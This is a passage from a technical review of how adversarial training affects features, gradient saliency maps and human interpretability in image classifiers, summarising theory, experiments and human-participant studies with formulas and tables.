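Allen-Zhu and Li (2020) argue in *Feature Purification* that adversarial training mostly cleans up a small part of each feature that ordinary training has already learned, rather than learning new robust features or removing existing non-robust ones.

They prove this for a simplified kind of data, in which each input is x = Mz + ξ. The columns of M are d patterns at right angles to one another, z lists the strength of each pattern, and ξ is noise. Only about k of the strengths are non-zero, and the label is the sign of a weighted sum of them. After ordinary training, many of the hidden neurons in a two-layer ReLU network have weights of roughly

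$$w_i \approx M_j + \frac{k}{d}\sum_{j'\neq j} w^{*}_{j'}\,M_{j'}$$

where w* holds the weights that determine the label, and constant factors are left out. The neuron has learned one clean pattern, Mⱼ, plus a faint trace of all the others, which Allen-Zhu and Li call a dense mixture. The mixture builds up because its direction correlates with the label on average, and gradient descent keeps adding a little of it.

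If d = 10,000, k = 25 and all constants equal 1, a typical clean input of length 1 changes the neuron's input through the mixture by about k/d = 0.0025, which is negligible. A perturbation of length 0.2 along the mixture changes it by 0.2 × k/√d = 0.05, or 20 times as much. Many neurons contain a similar mixture, so the effects add up. Clean images hardly activate the mixture, so removing it would hardly lower the loss in ordinary training.

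Allen-Zhu and Li then prove that training with the fast gradient method, a one-step attack, makes the network robust to every perturbation within the budget, including those a multi-step attack would find. This training changes the weights only slightly. Under the ℓ∞ norm, the fast gradient method is FGSM, so in this setting FGSM training achieves full robustness without catastrophic overfitting.

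The proof depends on strong assumptions:

- The number of dimensions is very large, and the network has enough training data.
- The strengths of the patterns are independent, and few patterns are active at once.
- The network has one hidden layer, and its output weights stay fixed.
- Adversarial training starts from a network that has already completed ordinary training.
- The budget is small, and it shrinks as more patterns become active.

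The ℓ∞ result needs a further condition on the patterns. The theorem establishes only that the mixtures no longer make the network vulnerable, not that the final neurons match the clean patterns exactly.

In experiments with AlexNet and ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10, Allen-Zhu and Li found that most neurons' weights before and after adversarial training had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 or more. In ResNet-34, this modest change was enough to raise robust accuracy from 0% to over 42%. Judging by eye, they also found that pictures of the neurons' features became cleaner, for example changing from a car mixed with other patterns to a plain car. The high similarity is less surprising given that adversarial training started from the ordinary network's weights.

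Allen-Zhu and Li disagree with Ilyas and colleagues largely because they use the word "feature" differently. Allen-Zhu and Li mean a neuron's weights, which adversarial training leaves mostly intact. Ilyas and colleagues mean a function of the image, and the projection of an image onto the dense mixture is such a function. It correlates with the label, and a small perturbation can reverse it, so it is a non-robust feature by their definition. Removing the mixture from every neuron amounts to discarding that feature.

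The proof conflicts more seriously with the idea that superposition is the main cause of adversarial vulnerability. It uses exactly as many patterns as dimensions, all at right angles to each other, so the network doesn't need to make features overlap. Ordinary training still makes the network vulnerable, which agrees with Stevinson and colleagues' conclusion that superposition isn't necessary for vulnerability.

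### Robust and non-robust features in the same patterns

The relabelling experiment doesn't show what non-robust features respond to. They could respond to quirks of the dataset that have nothing to do with the object, or to small parts of patterns that people recognise, such as the texture of a dog's nose. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, tested whether at least some respond to parts of recognisable patterns.

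They trained networks on images relabelled so that the networks would learn only non-robust features. They then tested these networks on images rebuilt from PGD-trained networks. Only robust features should predict the class in the rebuilt images, so if the two kinds of feature were unrelated, accuracy should be no better than chance. The ranges in the table cover four PGD-trained networks, with ℓ2 budgets from 1/16 to 1. ImageNet-9 is a set of 64×64 photographs in nine classes.

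| Training set | CIFAR-10, original test images | CIFAR-10, rebuilt | ImageNet-9, original test images | ImageNet-9, rebuilt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random targets | 46.8% | 21.4–23.4% | 49.2% | 24.3–31.4% |
| Fixed targets | 21.9% | 11.1–14.3% | 38.3% | 21.8–24.4% |
| Chance | 10% | 10% | 11.1% | 11.1% |

All the scores are above chance, and Springer and colleagues conclude that ordinary networks learn non-robust features entangled with robust ones. With the fixed targets, which again guard against leakage, the result is convincing on ImageNet-9 but weak on CIFAR-10, where the lowest score is only about one point above chance. Inversion also filters imperfectly, so the rebuilt images may still contain some non-robust patterns.

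This counts against a clean division between readable features and meaningless ones, though it is consistent with the finding that non-robust features are useful. A non-robust feature that adversarial training discards may be a small piece of something recognisable. Elimadi's toy data can't show this kind of entanglement because he made the weak and strong features independent.

### Images that robust networks accept

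Even a robust network can be confident about images that people wouldn't recognise. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, studied the set of all images that a network assigns to a chosen class with probability above 0.9, which they call the class's perceptual manifold. They sampled it by starting from random noise and following the gradient until the probability passed 0.9.

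They then estimated in how many directions the samples vary, using the participation ratio:

$$d_{\mathrm{PR}} = \frac{\big(\sum_j \lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}$$

where λⱼ is the variance of the samples along the j-th principal direction. If the samples vary equally in ten directions and not at all in the others, the ratio is 10. The maximum for CIFAR-10 is 3,072.

| Images | Robust accuracy at 8/255 | Participation ratio |
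|---|---|---|
| Real photographs of one class | – | About 10 |
| Samples from an ordinary network | 0% | About 3,060 |
| Samples from a single-step network by Wong and colleagues | 43.21% | 1,397 to 3,016, depending on the class |
| Samples from the most robust networks | About 70% | About 250 |

Across 18 networks, the ratio fell as robust accuracy rose. But even for the most robust networks, the samples' main directions of variation were only slightly closer to those of real photographs than chance would predict. Most samples looked like noise. A network with 71.07% robust accuracy produced recognisable horses, dogs and deer, the classes with its lowest ratios, while the single-step network produced nothing recognisable. These two networks also differ in architecture and training data, so the comparison doesn't show that single-step training caused the difference.

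Salvatore and colleagues argue that non-robust features can't fully explain adversarial examples, because robust networks compress the whole perceptual manifold rather than just ignoring certain features. The participation ratio is weak evidence for this compression, because it can be low even when samples vary in every direction. If samples varied equally in 3,062 directions and 300 times as much in each of the other ten, the ratio would be only about 41. A second estimate, based on distances between neighbouring samples, also fell with robustness, but it gives only a lower bound.

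The sampling method also affects how the samples look. Each search stops as soon as the probability passes 0.9, so a sample that needed little change still contains most of its starting noise. Engstrom and colleagues also started from noise when they made their recognisable inversions, but those had to match the activations of a particular image. A robust network can therefore produce recognisable inversions and still assign high probability to many unrecognisable images.

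These results also do not contradict those of Gorton and Lewis, who measured overlap between stored features rather than the range of images a network classifies with high confidence. A network could store its features at right angles and still assign high confidence to noise that happens to activate the features for some class.

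## Why robust training changes gradients: sparsity, alignment and the choice of norm

If adversarial training makes a network rely less on patterns that break under attack, its input gradients should change. Researchers disagree about why the gradients also look clearer. The simplest explanation starts with a linear classifier.

### Two pixels

Suppose a classifier distinguishes two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, using two pixels. Pixel 1 has the value x₁ = y and pixel 2 has the value x₂ = 0.2y, so pixel 2 carries a fainter signal. The classifier computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and predicts the class from the sign of this sum. Its margin is y times the sum, which is positive when the prediction is right. The classifier is trained to make the margin large.

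An ℓ∞ attack moves each pixel by up to ε in the harmful direction, which lowers the margin by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. With ε = 0.3 and positive weights, the worst-case margin is

$$(1-0.3)\,w_1 + (0.2-0.3)\,w_2 = 0.7\,w_1 - 0.1\,w_2$$

Each unit of weight on pixel 1 adds 0.7 to the margin, and each unit on pixel 2 subtracts 0.1. A negative weight on pixel 2 would reduce the margin even more, so robust training sets that weight to zero. The gradient of a linear score is its weights, so the gradient map shows only pixel 1. With ε = 0.1, each unit of weight on pixel 2 would add 0.1 to the margin, and training would keep the pixel.

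An ℓ2 attack instead lowers the margin by ε times the Euclidean length of the weights. This table shows the smallest perturbation that brings the margin to zero in each norm.

| Weights on pixels 1 and 2 | Smallest ℓ∞ perturbation | Smallest ℓ2 perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1, 0.2 | 0.87 | 1.02 |
| 1, 1 | 0.60 | 0.85 |

Dropping pixel 2 gives the most robustness under ℓ∞. Under ℓ2, the best weights are proportional to the signals, 1 to 0.2. Ordinary gradient descent from zero weights would also reach this ratio, so ℓ2 training doesn't make the gradient sparser in this example.

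### From sparse weights to sparse maps

Chalasani, Chen and colleagues (2018) prove a more general version for one-layer classifiers in *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training*. They define a pixel's strength as the average of its value times the label. The strengths in the example are 1 and 0.2. If a pixel is independent of the others within each class and its weight has the right sign, a training step under an ℓ∞ attack increases the weight on average by at most a positive factor times (strength − ε). Weights on pixels weaker than ε therefore shrink on average.

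The proof describes one average step rather than the final weights. It also covers groups of pixels that are independent of all the others within each class, but neighbouring pixels in photographs are strongly correlated.

To see whether deep networks behave the same way, Chalasani and colleagues measured the sparsity of Integrated Gradients maps with the Gini index, which is higher when a few pixels account for most of the map. They compared adversarial training with ℓ1 regularisation, which is ordinary training plus a penalty on the sum of the weights' absolute values. Each cell shows the increase in the Gini index over ordinary training alone, followed by the loss of clean accuracy in percentage points. Mushroom and Spambase contain tabular data rather than images, and their classifiers had one layer.

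| Dataset | Adversarial training | ℓ1 regularisation |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.06, 0.8 | 0.004, 0.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.06, 4.7 | 0.008, 3.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.081, 0.57 | 0.022, 1.51 |
| Mushroom | 0.06, 2.5 | 0.06, 2.6 |
| Spambase | 0.17, 0.9 | 0.15, 0.1 |

In the one-layer classifiers, the penalty on weights worked about as well as adversarial training. In the image networks, the penalty had much less effect, so their sparser maps probably don't come simply from sparser weights.

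### Penalising the gradient itself

In a deep network, an attack with a very small budget ε raises the loss by about ε times the ℓ1 norm of the input gradient. Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, turn this approximation into a theorem about two-layer ReLU networks with two classes. Their training objective adds two terms to the ordinary loss. The first measures how far an attack can push the output in the wrong direction, and the second is weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights.

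The theorem applies as the training set and hidden layer grow without limit while the budget and weight decay shrink to zero at suitable rates. The best networks then approach a classifier that is as accurate as the data allow. If several classifiers are equally accurate, the networks approach one that minimises the average ℓ1 norm of the gradient plus a measure of the network's complexity. ℓ1 penalties are well known for producing sparse solutions. For ℓ2 attacks, the gradient's Euclidean length replaces the ℓ1 norm, so the theorem doesn't predict sparsity.

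Lunk and colleagues illustrate this with two-dimensional data in which the labels inside a central square are random, with both classes equally likely, so every boundary through the square is equally accurate. Ordinary training produced a boundary that oscillated wildly there. ℓ∞ training produced one with stretches parallel to the axes, where the output depends on only one of the two coordinates. ℓ2 training produced a roughly diagonal one, where the output depends on both.

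The theorem doesn't cover much of ordinary practice. Its objective matches standard adversarial training only for certain losses, not including the usual cross-entropy. The theorem also assumes that training finds the best possible weights. Its limiting classifier loses no clean accuracy, whereas networks trained at 8/255 lose a good deal, so the theorem may not apply to budgets that large.

The experiments address some of these gaps. Lunk and colleagues trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 with five random seeds per budget, and tested ImageNet ResNet-50s that other researchers had trained. On both datasets, larger ℓ∞ budgets lowered the gradients' ℓ1 norm and increased the share of gradient values below a fixed threshold. This happened even with small budgets that barely changed clean accuracy.

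A threshold count also rises if the whole gradient merely shrinks, so they added Hoyer sparsity, which ignores overall size:

$$\text{Hoyer}(g) = \frac{\sqrt{d}-\lVert g\rVert_1/\lVert g\rVert_2}{\sqrt{d}-1}$$

Here d is the number of pixel values. The score is 0 if all the gradient values have the same size and 1 if only one of them is non-zero. It also rose with the ℓ∞ budget on both datasets.

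As a control, Lunk and colleagues trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 against ℓ2 attacks. This lowered the gradient's ℓ1 norm, but its Hoyer sparsity barely changed, falling slightly as the attack budget grew. Stronger weight decay without attacks also had little effect on sparsity. This is good evidence that the sparsity comes from the ℓ∞ attack and not from robust training in general.

But a sparse gradient isn't necessarily readable. In two-layer networks that distinguished frogs from ships, the gradients' Hoyer sparsity was about 0.12 after ordinary training and 0.20 after ℓ∞ training, while a map of normally distributed random numbers would score about 0.21. Conversely, the ℓ2-trained networks of Tsipras and colleagues had readable gradients, although the control suggests that ℓ2 training doesn't make gradients sparser.

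A structured gradient map doesn't necessarily mean that the network has detected the class in question. Lunk and colleagues plotted the gradients of the "goldfish" and "tennis ball" scores for a photograph of a hummingbird. These maps, too, were sparser and more structured in the adversarially trained networks than in the ordinary one, though this evidence comes from only one photograph.

### Distance from the boundary

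Sparsity can't explain the readable gradients of ℓ2-trained networks, but their resemblance to the image might. Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, define the alignment between an image x and the gradient g of the predicted class's score as

$$\alpha(x) = \frac{|x\cdot g|}{\lVert g\rVert_2}$$

For a linear classifier with no constant term, the alignment equals the Euclidean distance from x to the decision boundary. In the two-pixel example, the image (1, 0.2) has an alignment of 0.85 with the weights (1, 1) and 1.02 with the weights (1, 0.2), which match the distances in the ℓ2 column of the table. The distance is largest when the gradient is a positive or negative multiple of the image.

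A similar identity holds for ReLU networks without bias terms (the constants added in each layer). It uses a linear approximation of the network around the image, and the difference between the predicted class's score and the score of the other class whose boundary is nearest under that approximation. With bias terms, the estimated distance can exceed the alignment by an amount that depends on those terms.

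Etmann and colleagues tested the link on 16 MNIST networks and on a series of ResNet-50s for ImageNet. They made the networks robust by penalizing the size of the input gradient, as Ross and Doshi-Velez had done, rather than by adversarial training. They measured robustness by searching for the smallest successful perturbation of each of 1,000 images.

The median alignment rose steadily with the median robustness on ImageNet, but on MNIST it rose and then levelled off. Etmann and colleagues attribute the difference to the bias terms, whose share of the bound shrank on ImageNet as robustness increased but grew on MNIST. They conjecture that the penalty made the complicated ImageNet networks behave more like linear ones.

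The link was much weaker for individual images. Within a single MNIST network, the more robust images also had higher alignment. Within an ImageNet network there was no visible correlation, so a clear map for one photograph is little evidence of how easily an attack could change the network's prediction for it. The ImageNet gradients also matched the negative of the image about as often as the image itself, but the formula takes an absolute value and so doesn't distinguish the two.

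Alignment is also an imperfect measure of interpretability. Like the edge-map score of Wang and colleagues, it would give a high score to a gradient that simply copied the image. On MNIST, blank pixels have the value 0, so correctly marking a missing pen stroke does not raise a map's score. Etmann and colleagues warn against treating alignment and interpretability as the same.

### Sensitivity to unnatural changes

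*Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, by Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju, explains these gradients in terms of directions in image space rather than single pixels. It uses the image manifold, the thin surface of natural-looking images on which Kim and colleagues based their distance measure. The gradient at each image splits into a part along the manifold and a part at right angles to it. Changes at right angles to the manifold look like noise to a person.

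Suppose the linear example had a third pixel that was 0 in every training image. Ordinary gradient descent would never change its weight, because the pixel adds nothing to any score, so a meaningless random starting value would stay in the gradient map. Adversarial training would shrink the weight towards zero under both norms, because an attack can alter that pixel.

Srinivas and colleagues call a network off-manifold robust if its output responds less to random noise off the manifold than to random noise in general. They prove that, for very small noise, this is equivalent to having a gradient that lies mostly along the manifold. If the parts of the gradient along and off the manifold have lengths 3 and 1, the off-manifold part accounts for 1/(9 + 1), or 10%, of both the gradient's squared length and the average squared response to noise. The two properties are therefore almost the same,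 and the theorem does not explain why robust training reduces the off-manifold part.

They argue that robust training penalises sensitivity in every direction, but the network needs some sensitivity along the manifold to tell the classes apart. Removing the off-manifold sensitivity doesn't reduce training accuracy, so training removes that part first. They support this with an argument for linear models and with experiments, but acknowledge that they have no rigorous proof for deep networks.

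The experiments used CIFAR-10 ResNet-18s trained with gradient penalties, random noise or ℓ2 PGD, with ten seeds each. Networks with little or no robust training were more sensitive off the manifold than along it. As training became stronger, off-manifold sensitivity fell while sensitivity along the manifold stayed roughly constant. Beyond a certain strength, sensitivity along the manifold fell too, and accuracy dropped steeply. This explains why gradient alignment is best at an intermediate level of robustness.

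The second part of the account is about relevance. Srinivas and colleagues divide each image into a signal, which carries information about the class, and a distractor, which doesn't. They prove that an ideal classifier's gradients ignore the distractor, and propose that people find gradients readable when the gradients do this. To test this, they added a letter "A" to MNIST images as a distractor. The ordinary network was less sensitive to noise on the letter than on the digit, and the gap was much larger in the PGD-trained network.

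Many datasets don't divide so neatly. If water predicts ships, the water is part of the signal, and even an ideal classifier's gradient may highlight it. The main measurements on photographs also can't test the second part well, because they compare gradients with a generative model's estimate of what would make the whole image, including the background, more probable.

### Whether robustness is the cause

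In *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019) looked for the effect in networks made robust without adversarial training. They used randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and averages the results. Their main network was an ImageNet ResNet-50 trained on images with added noise of standard deviation 0.5.

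When PGD with an ℓ2 budget of 40 was used to push photographs towards other classes, the smoothed network's images took on features of the target class, as an adversarially trained network's did, but an ordinary network's did not. With less smoothing noise, PGD scattered these features around the image. It tended to draw a single object when the noise was increased, which also makes the network more robust but less accurate.

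So adversarial examples aren't necessary for readable gradients. *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* (2022) offers a possible mechanism, which is that the loss for training on noisy images contains a term that would favour aligned gradients. But Kaur and colleagues judged their images by eye. The gradient of a smoothed network is also an average over noisy copies of the image, much like a SmoothGrad map, so some of the clarity may come from averaging rather than robustness.

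Training for clear gradients and measuring robustness afterwards tests the link in the other direction. Noack, Ahern and colleagues (2019), in *An Empirical Study on the Relation between Network Interpretability and Adversarial Robustness*, minimised

$$L(\theta,x,y) - \lambda_d \cos\big(g(x),\,I(x)\big) + \lambda_m \lVert g(x)\rVert_2$$

where g is the gradient of the correct class's score and I is a target map. The second term rewards gradients that match the target, and the third keeps them small. The best targets were SmoothGrad maps from a network trained with ℓ2 PGD. As controls, they used maps from an ordinary network and robust maps with all the pixels shuffled.

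| Training | MNIST, clean | MNIST, ℓ∞ 0.2 | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.50% | 9.32% | 95.00% | 0.74% |
| Shuffled robust maps | 97.28% | 54.36% | 85.70% | 29.19% |
| Maps from an ordinary network | 98.04% | 55.98% | 84.39% | 28.00% |
| Penalty on all gradients, no target | 98.12% | 60.58% | 85.41% | 32.27% |
| Robust maps | 98.18% | 66.92% | 85.69% | 46.64% |
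| ℓ2 PGD | 99.39% | 73.01% | 90.34% | 59.43% |

Most of the gain appeared even with shuffled targets, which mean nothing to a person, so much of it must come from keeping the gradients small. Unshuffled robust maps added another 13 points on MNIST and 17 on CIFAR-10. When Noack and colleagues shuffled a growing share of the pixels on MNIST, robustness fell even though the gradients also shrank, so the content of the target matters as well as the size of the gradient.

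Whether its readability matters is less clear. The useful targets came from a network that was already robust, so they may have passed on information about which features survive an attack. Targets from an ordinary network did no better than shuffled ones on CIFAR-10. Noack and colleagues argue that the method does more than copy a robust network, because SmoothGrad targets usually worked better than plain gradients from the same network, but both kinds of target came from that robust network.

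Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, also trained networks directly for aligned gradients, on several datasets and architectures, and found that better alignment brought more robustness. The two properties support each other, most likely because a network that responds weakly to irrelevant changes is harder to attack and also has less noise in its gradients.

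### Stability of the maps

A useful map should also change little when the image changes slightly. For one-layer classifiers, Chalasani and colleagues prove that ℓ∞ adversarial training is equivalent to ordinary training with a penalty on unstable Integrated Gradients explanations. The penalty is a proxy for stability, because it measures how much of the change in loss between two nearby images Integrated Gradients attributes to the pixels, not how much the map itself changes.

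The results for deep networks are mixed. Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, found that adversarial training typically made saliency maps sparser and more stable relative to changes in the input, but could make them less stable relative to the output. The maps sometimes changed noticeably under perturbations that left the prediction the same.

Part of this could come from how the score is calculated. If it divides the change in the map by the change in the output, a robust network is at a disadvantage because its output changes so little. A map change of 0.1 gives a ratio of 1 if the output changes by 0.1, but 10 if the output changes by 0.01. Bhusal and colleagues added a small block to the network that smooths its internal feature maps, which consistently improved stability and kept most of the sparsity and robustness.

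### Predictions for FGSM training

None of these theories was built to explain catastrophic overfitting, so their implications for FGSM training have to be inferred. In the two-pixel example, FGSM finds the worst attack in one step, and FGSM and PGD training would both drop pixel 2. In a deep network that hasn't collapsed, an FGSM step raises the loss by roughly ε times the gradient's ℓ1 norm. The sparsity theory therefore predicts that both methods produce similarly sparse gradients while the perturbation budget is small.

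After a collapse, the loss at the end of the FGSM step no longer reflects the size of the gradient, so training stops pushing the gradients towards sparsity. The theory doesn't cover what replaces this pressure. The gradients might be at their sparsest just before the collapse, since Mehouachi and Jabari suggest that concentrated gradients help to cause it. Measuring Hoyer sparsity after every epoch would test this, because for images with thousands of pixels it is almost exactly 1 minus Mehouachi and Jabari's cosine between the FGSM step and the gradient.

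If Etmann and colleagues are right, alignment should rise while FGSM training makes the network more robust, then fall when the decision boundary moves back close to the images. The link between robustness and alignment should also weaken, because a collapsed network is far from linear. The off-manifold account predicts that gradients will become noisy again, since training no longer penalises sensitivity to most unnatural changes. The high-frequency perturbations that Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues saw after a collapse fit this prediction.

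All three accounts are consistent with clear maps before a collapse and noisy ones after it, so that comparison alone couldn't decide between them. Comparing FGSM with single-step ℓ2 training in networks that stayed robust would be more informative. The sparsity theory predicts higher Hoyer sparsity only for FGSM, while the other two accounts don't predict a difference.

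## What people can read in robust models: tests with human participants

The claim also needs tests with participants, because sparsity and alignment scores don't measure whether people can read a gradient map. In these tests, adversarial training greatly helps people recognise an object in an image generated from a network, but helps them much less to predict what a unit responds to.

### Recognising metamers

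Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, tested whether networks and people ignore the same differences between images. They used representation inversion from white noise to generate model metamers, images that produce nearly the same activations as a natural photograph at a chosen layer, and repeated this for layers at many depths. Once one layer matches, every later layer matches too, so the network assigns the metamer and the photograph to the same class. If the network ignores only what people ignore, people should also see the same kind of object in both.

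The researchers accepted a search only if the activations matched far better than those of random pairs of training images and the network gave the metamer the right class. Failed searches therefore can't explain why a metamer is unrecognisable.

Participants saw each image briefly, followed by a noise mask, and then chose one of 16 categories, so guessing would be right 6.25% of the time. Two groups of 22 and 21 people viewed metamers from ten networks without adversarial training. Their accuracy fell from layer to layer and was close to guessing at the last ones. Many of the metamers from late layers looked like noise.

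Feather and colleagues then tested five adversarially trained ResNet-50 and AlexNet networks, with 20 participants for each architecture. Metamers from all five were more recognisable than those from the ordinary network of the same architecture, mainly in the deep layers. The differences were very large compared with the variation between participants (F above 104 in every comparison). But metamers from the deep layers were still harder to recognise than photographs, and the 16-way choice overstates how recognisable they are, since a vague outline may be enough to tell an animal from a vehicle.

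As a control, the researchers trained networks on random perturbations of the same size as the adversarial ones. This didn't produce the benefit, so training on slightly altered images isn't enough. Kaur and colleagues did get readable images from a network trained on random noise, but they used much more noise. Theirs had a standard deviation of 0.5, while a perturbation with an ℓ2 length of 3 changes each value in a 224×224 photograph by only about 0.008 on average.

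Image smoothness and shape bias also failed to explain why adversarial training made metamers easier to recognise. Favouring smooth images during the search made an ordinary AlexNet's metamers easier to recognise, but not as much as adversarial training did. Training on stylised photographs, which increases shape bias, made no measurable difference in either architecture. A preference for shape therefore doesn't by itself make a network's internal features more human-like.

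The degree of robustness also doesn't reliably predict how recognisable the metamers are. Across 26 networks, robustness and recognition of the final layer's metamers had a rank correlation of 0.73, but most of this came from the difference between networks with and without adversarial training. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation was 0.31 and not statistically significant (p = 0.099), though a weak link is still possible.

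Two modified AlexNets were equally robust without adversarial training, but people recognised one network's metamers much more often than the other's. The network with the more recognisable metamers blurs its internal feature maps before shrinking them. The other begins with fixed filters modelled on the visual cortex and adds noise to their responses during training.

### Searching farther from the photograph

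A metamer search stays as close as possible to a photograph's activations, so it may miss stranger images that the network accepts as the same class. Tausani, Muratore and colleagues (2025), in *Stretching Beyond the Obvious*, looked for these images with a method called Stretch-and-Squeeze. It pursues two goals at once:

$$\max_x\; \lVert a_k(x)-a_k(x_{\text{ref}})\rVert_2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \min_x\; \lvert u(x)-u(x_{\text{ref}})\rvert$$

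Here x_ref is a reference image, a_k(x) is the activations at layer k, and u(x) is the score of the reference's class. The search "stretches" the activations at layer k as far as it can from the reference's while keeping the class score about the same. In each round, a generator network turns 50 lists of 4,096 numbers into images. The search ranks the images by how well they meet both goals and uses the best to produce the next round. It runs for up to 500 rounds and doesn't use gradients.

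In a late layer of a robust ResNet-50, stretched images were at a distance of 406 from their references, compared with 239 between two photographs of the same class and an average of 8.3 between metamers and their photographs. Stretching the pixels mostly changed brightness and contrast, stretching a middle layer changed texture and colour, and stretching a late layer changed things like the viewpoint or the number of objects.

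Tausani and colleagues tested 25 people on images from an ordinary ResNet-50 and from one trained adversarially with an ℓ2 budget of 3. Each person classified 540 images into 12 categories, so random guessing would be right 8.3% of the time. Each image appeared for 50 milliseconds, followed shortly by a noise mask.

The images that most strongly activated the robust network's class units were about as easy for people to classify as real photographs. Those from the ordinary network were much harder (z = 32.96, where z is the difference divided by its standard error). People were also clearly better overall at classifying the robust network's stretched images (z = 36.63), but stretching at a deeper layer had opposite effects for the two networks. In the table, a positive z means people were better at classifying images stretched at the deeper layer.

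| Layers compared | ℓ2-robust network | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|
| Middle layer and pixels | −4.66 | −0.99 (not significant) |
| Late layer and middle layer | −4.94 | 8.41 |
| Late layer and pixels | −9.52 | 7.49 |

Tausani and colleagues print the 8.41 with a minus sign, but this must be a misprint, because their text and the other two comparisons for the ordinary network imply a positive value.

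They also gave the images to six ordinary and six ℓ2-robust networks, which they call observers. The robust observers followed the human pattern more consistently than the ordinary ones. This table shows the observers' average accuracy, not people's.

| Stretched layer | Robust network's images, robust observers | Ordinary network's images, robust observers | Robust network's images, ordinary observers | Ordinary network's images, ordinary observers |
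|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 93.6% | 22.4% | 84.3% | 39.7% |
| Middle | 85.7% | 25.6% | 72.2% | 47.6% |
| Late | 88.8% | 63.6% | 72.1% | 77.9% |

For robust observers, the robust network's advantage shrinks from 71 points to 25. For ordinary observers, it disappears at the late layer.

Some of the ordinary network's improvement with depth may come from the search itself. In similar runs covering 77 classes, 87% of the ordinary network's searches reached the 500-round limit without meeting their target when stretching pixels, compared with 6% at the late layer. The pixel-stretched images may therefore have been weaker examples of their class. The robust network's searches also succeeded more often at the late layer, so failed searches can't explain its decline. That decline is better evidence that ℓ2 training leaves a network with high-level invariances that people don't share.

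The result was different for a ResNet-50 trained with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. Other ℓ∞-robust networks classified its stretched images with accuracy that stayed near the maximum or rose with depth. Tausani and colleagues conclude that ℓ∞ training produces more interpretable invariances than ℓ2 training. But no people saw these images, and ordinary networks classified them less accurately. The ℓ∞-robust networks may have agreed simply because they had similar training.

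### Predicting what activates a unit

People can recognise an image without knowing what any unit in the network does. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) tested how well people understood individual units in nine networks, including an adversarially trained ResNet-50. Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a unit and nine that activated it very weakly, all either photographs or feature visualisations. They then chose which of two new photographs activated the unit more strongly, so guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

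The researchers chose 84 random units from each network and had 30 people judge each unit. With photographs as examples, people scored about 80% on all nine networks, including the robust one. With feature visualisations, they did significantly better on the robust ResNet-50 than on the ordinary one, and better than on any other network except GoogLeNet, an older architecture. Photographs were far more helpful than visualisations, even for the robust network.

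Adversarial training seems to have improved the pictures of the units more than the units themselves. If it had made each unit respond to one clear concept, people should also have found the robust units easier to predict from photographs. This counts against Gorton and Lewis's assumption that less superposition makes units more readable, though Zimmermann and colleagues tested only one robust network and didn't measure its superposition.

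The 80% also comes from the easiest version of the task, in which the two new photographs are the ones in ImageNet that activate the unit most and least. When Zimmermann and colleagues used slightly less extreme photographs, accuracy dropped sharply for an ordinary ResNet-50, and with feature visualisations it fell almost to 50%. They didn't run this harder test on the robust network, so its advantage may not extend to more typical images.

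Another problem with the task is that people can answer by ruling out the wrong photograph. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Capability ≠ Interpretability* by replacing the strongly activating examples with photographs from the middle of the unit's range, which should have reduced accuracy to 50%. People still scored 60.0% on an ordinary ResNet-50 and 53.6% on a vision transformer, ViT-B/32. The original scores were 83% and 80%, so the transformer's score was further above its baseline. Nobody has measured this baseline for the robust ResNet-50. If it differs from the ordinary model's, comparing their original scores could hide a real advantage or suggest one that doesn't exist.

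### A newer measure

Colin and colleagues replaced the two-choice task with tests that participants could not answer by ruling out a wrong option. They used sparse autoencoders to extract features from a network's last layer, because single units often mix several concepts. Participants saw a visualisation of a feature, nine photographs that strongly activated it and heatmaps showing where it was active. They then either clicked where they expected the feature to be active in a new photograph or described the feature in words.

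The score for a click depends on the percentile p of the heatmap value at that point. If p_μ is the percentile of the heatmap's average value, a click above the average scores

$$s = 0.5 + 0.5\,\frac{p-p_\mu}{1-p_\mu}$$

and a similar formula covers clicks below it. If the average is at the 70th percentile and the click at the 85th, the score is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.15/0.30 = 0.75. Clicking on a point with the average value always scores 0.5, whether the feature is active in a small area or a large one, which makes networks easier to compare.

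The analysis covers six vision transformers and about 13,400 responses from 377 people. Median click scores, multiplied by 100, ranged from 71 for DINOv2, trained on unlabelled images, to 86 for ViT-B, trained on labelled ones. Colin and colleagues list no adversarially trained network among the six, so the most careful current test can't show whether robust networks have more readable features.

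DINOv2's features had the lowest click score, but participants were more confident in their descriptions of them than in their descriptions of any other network's features. This is a reason to distrust judgements made by eye, which much of the evidence about robust networks depends on. A feature visualisation from a robust network could likewise look clear and still mislead people about what the feature does.

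Features that were active in small areas were easier to locate. Across the six networks, the Hoyer sparsity of the heatmaps had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the click score. ℓ∞ training raises the Hoyer sparsity of input gradients, but it may not have the same effect on these heatmaps. Hoyer sparsity also ignores position, so a few bright pixels get the same score whether they form one patch or are scattered.

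### Matching where experts look

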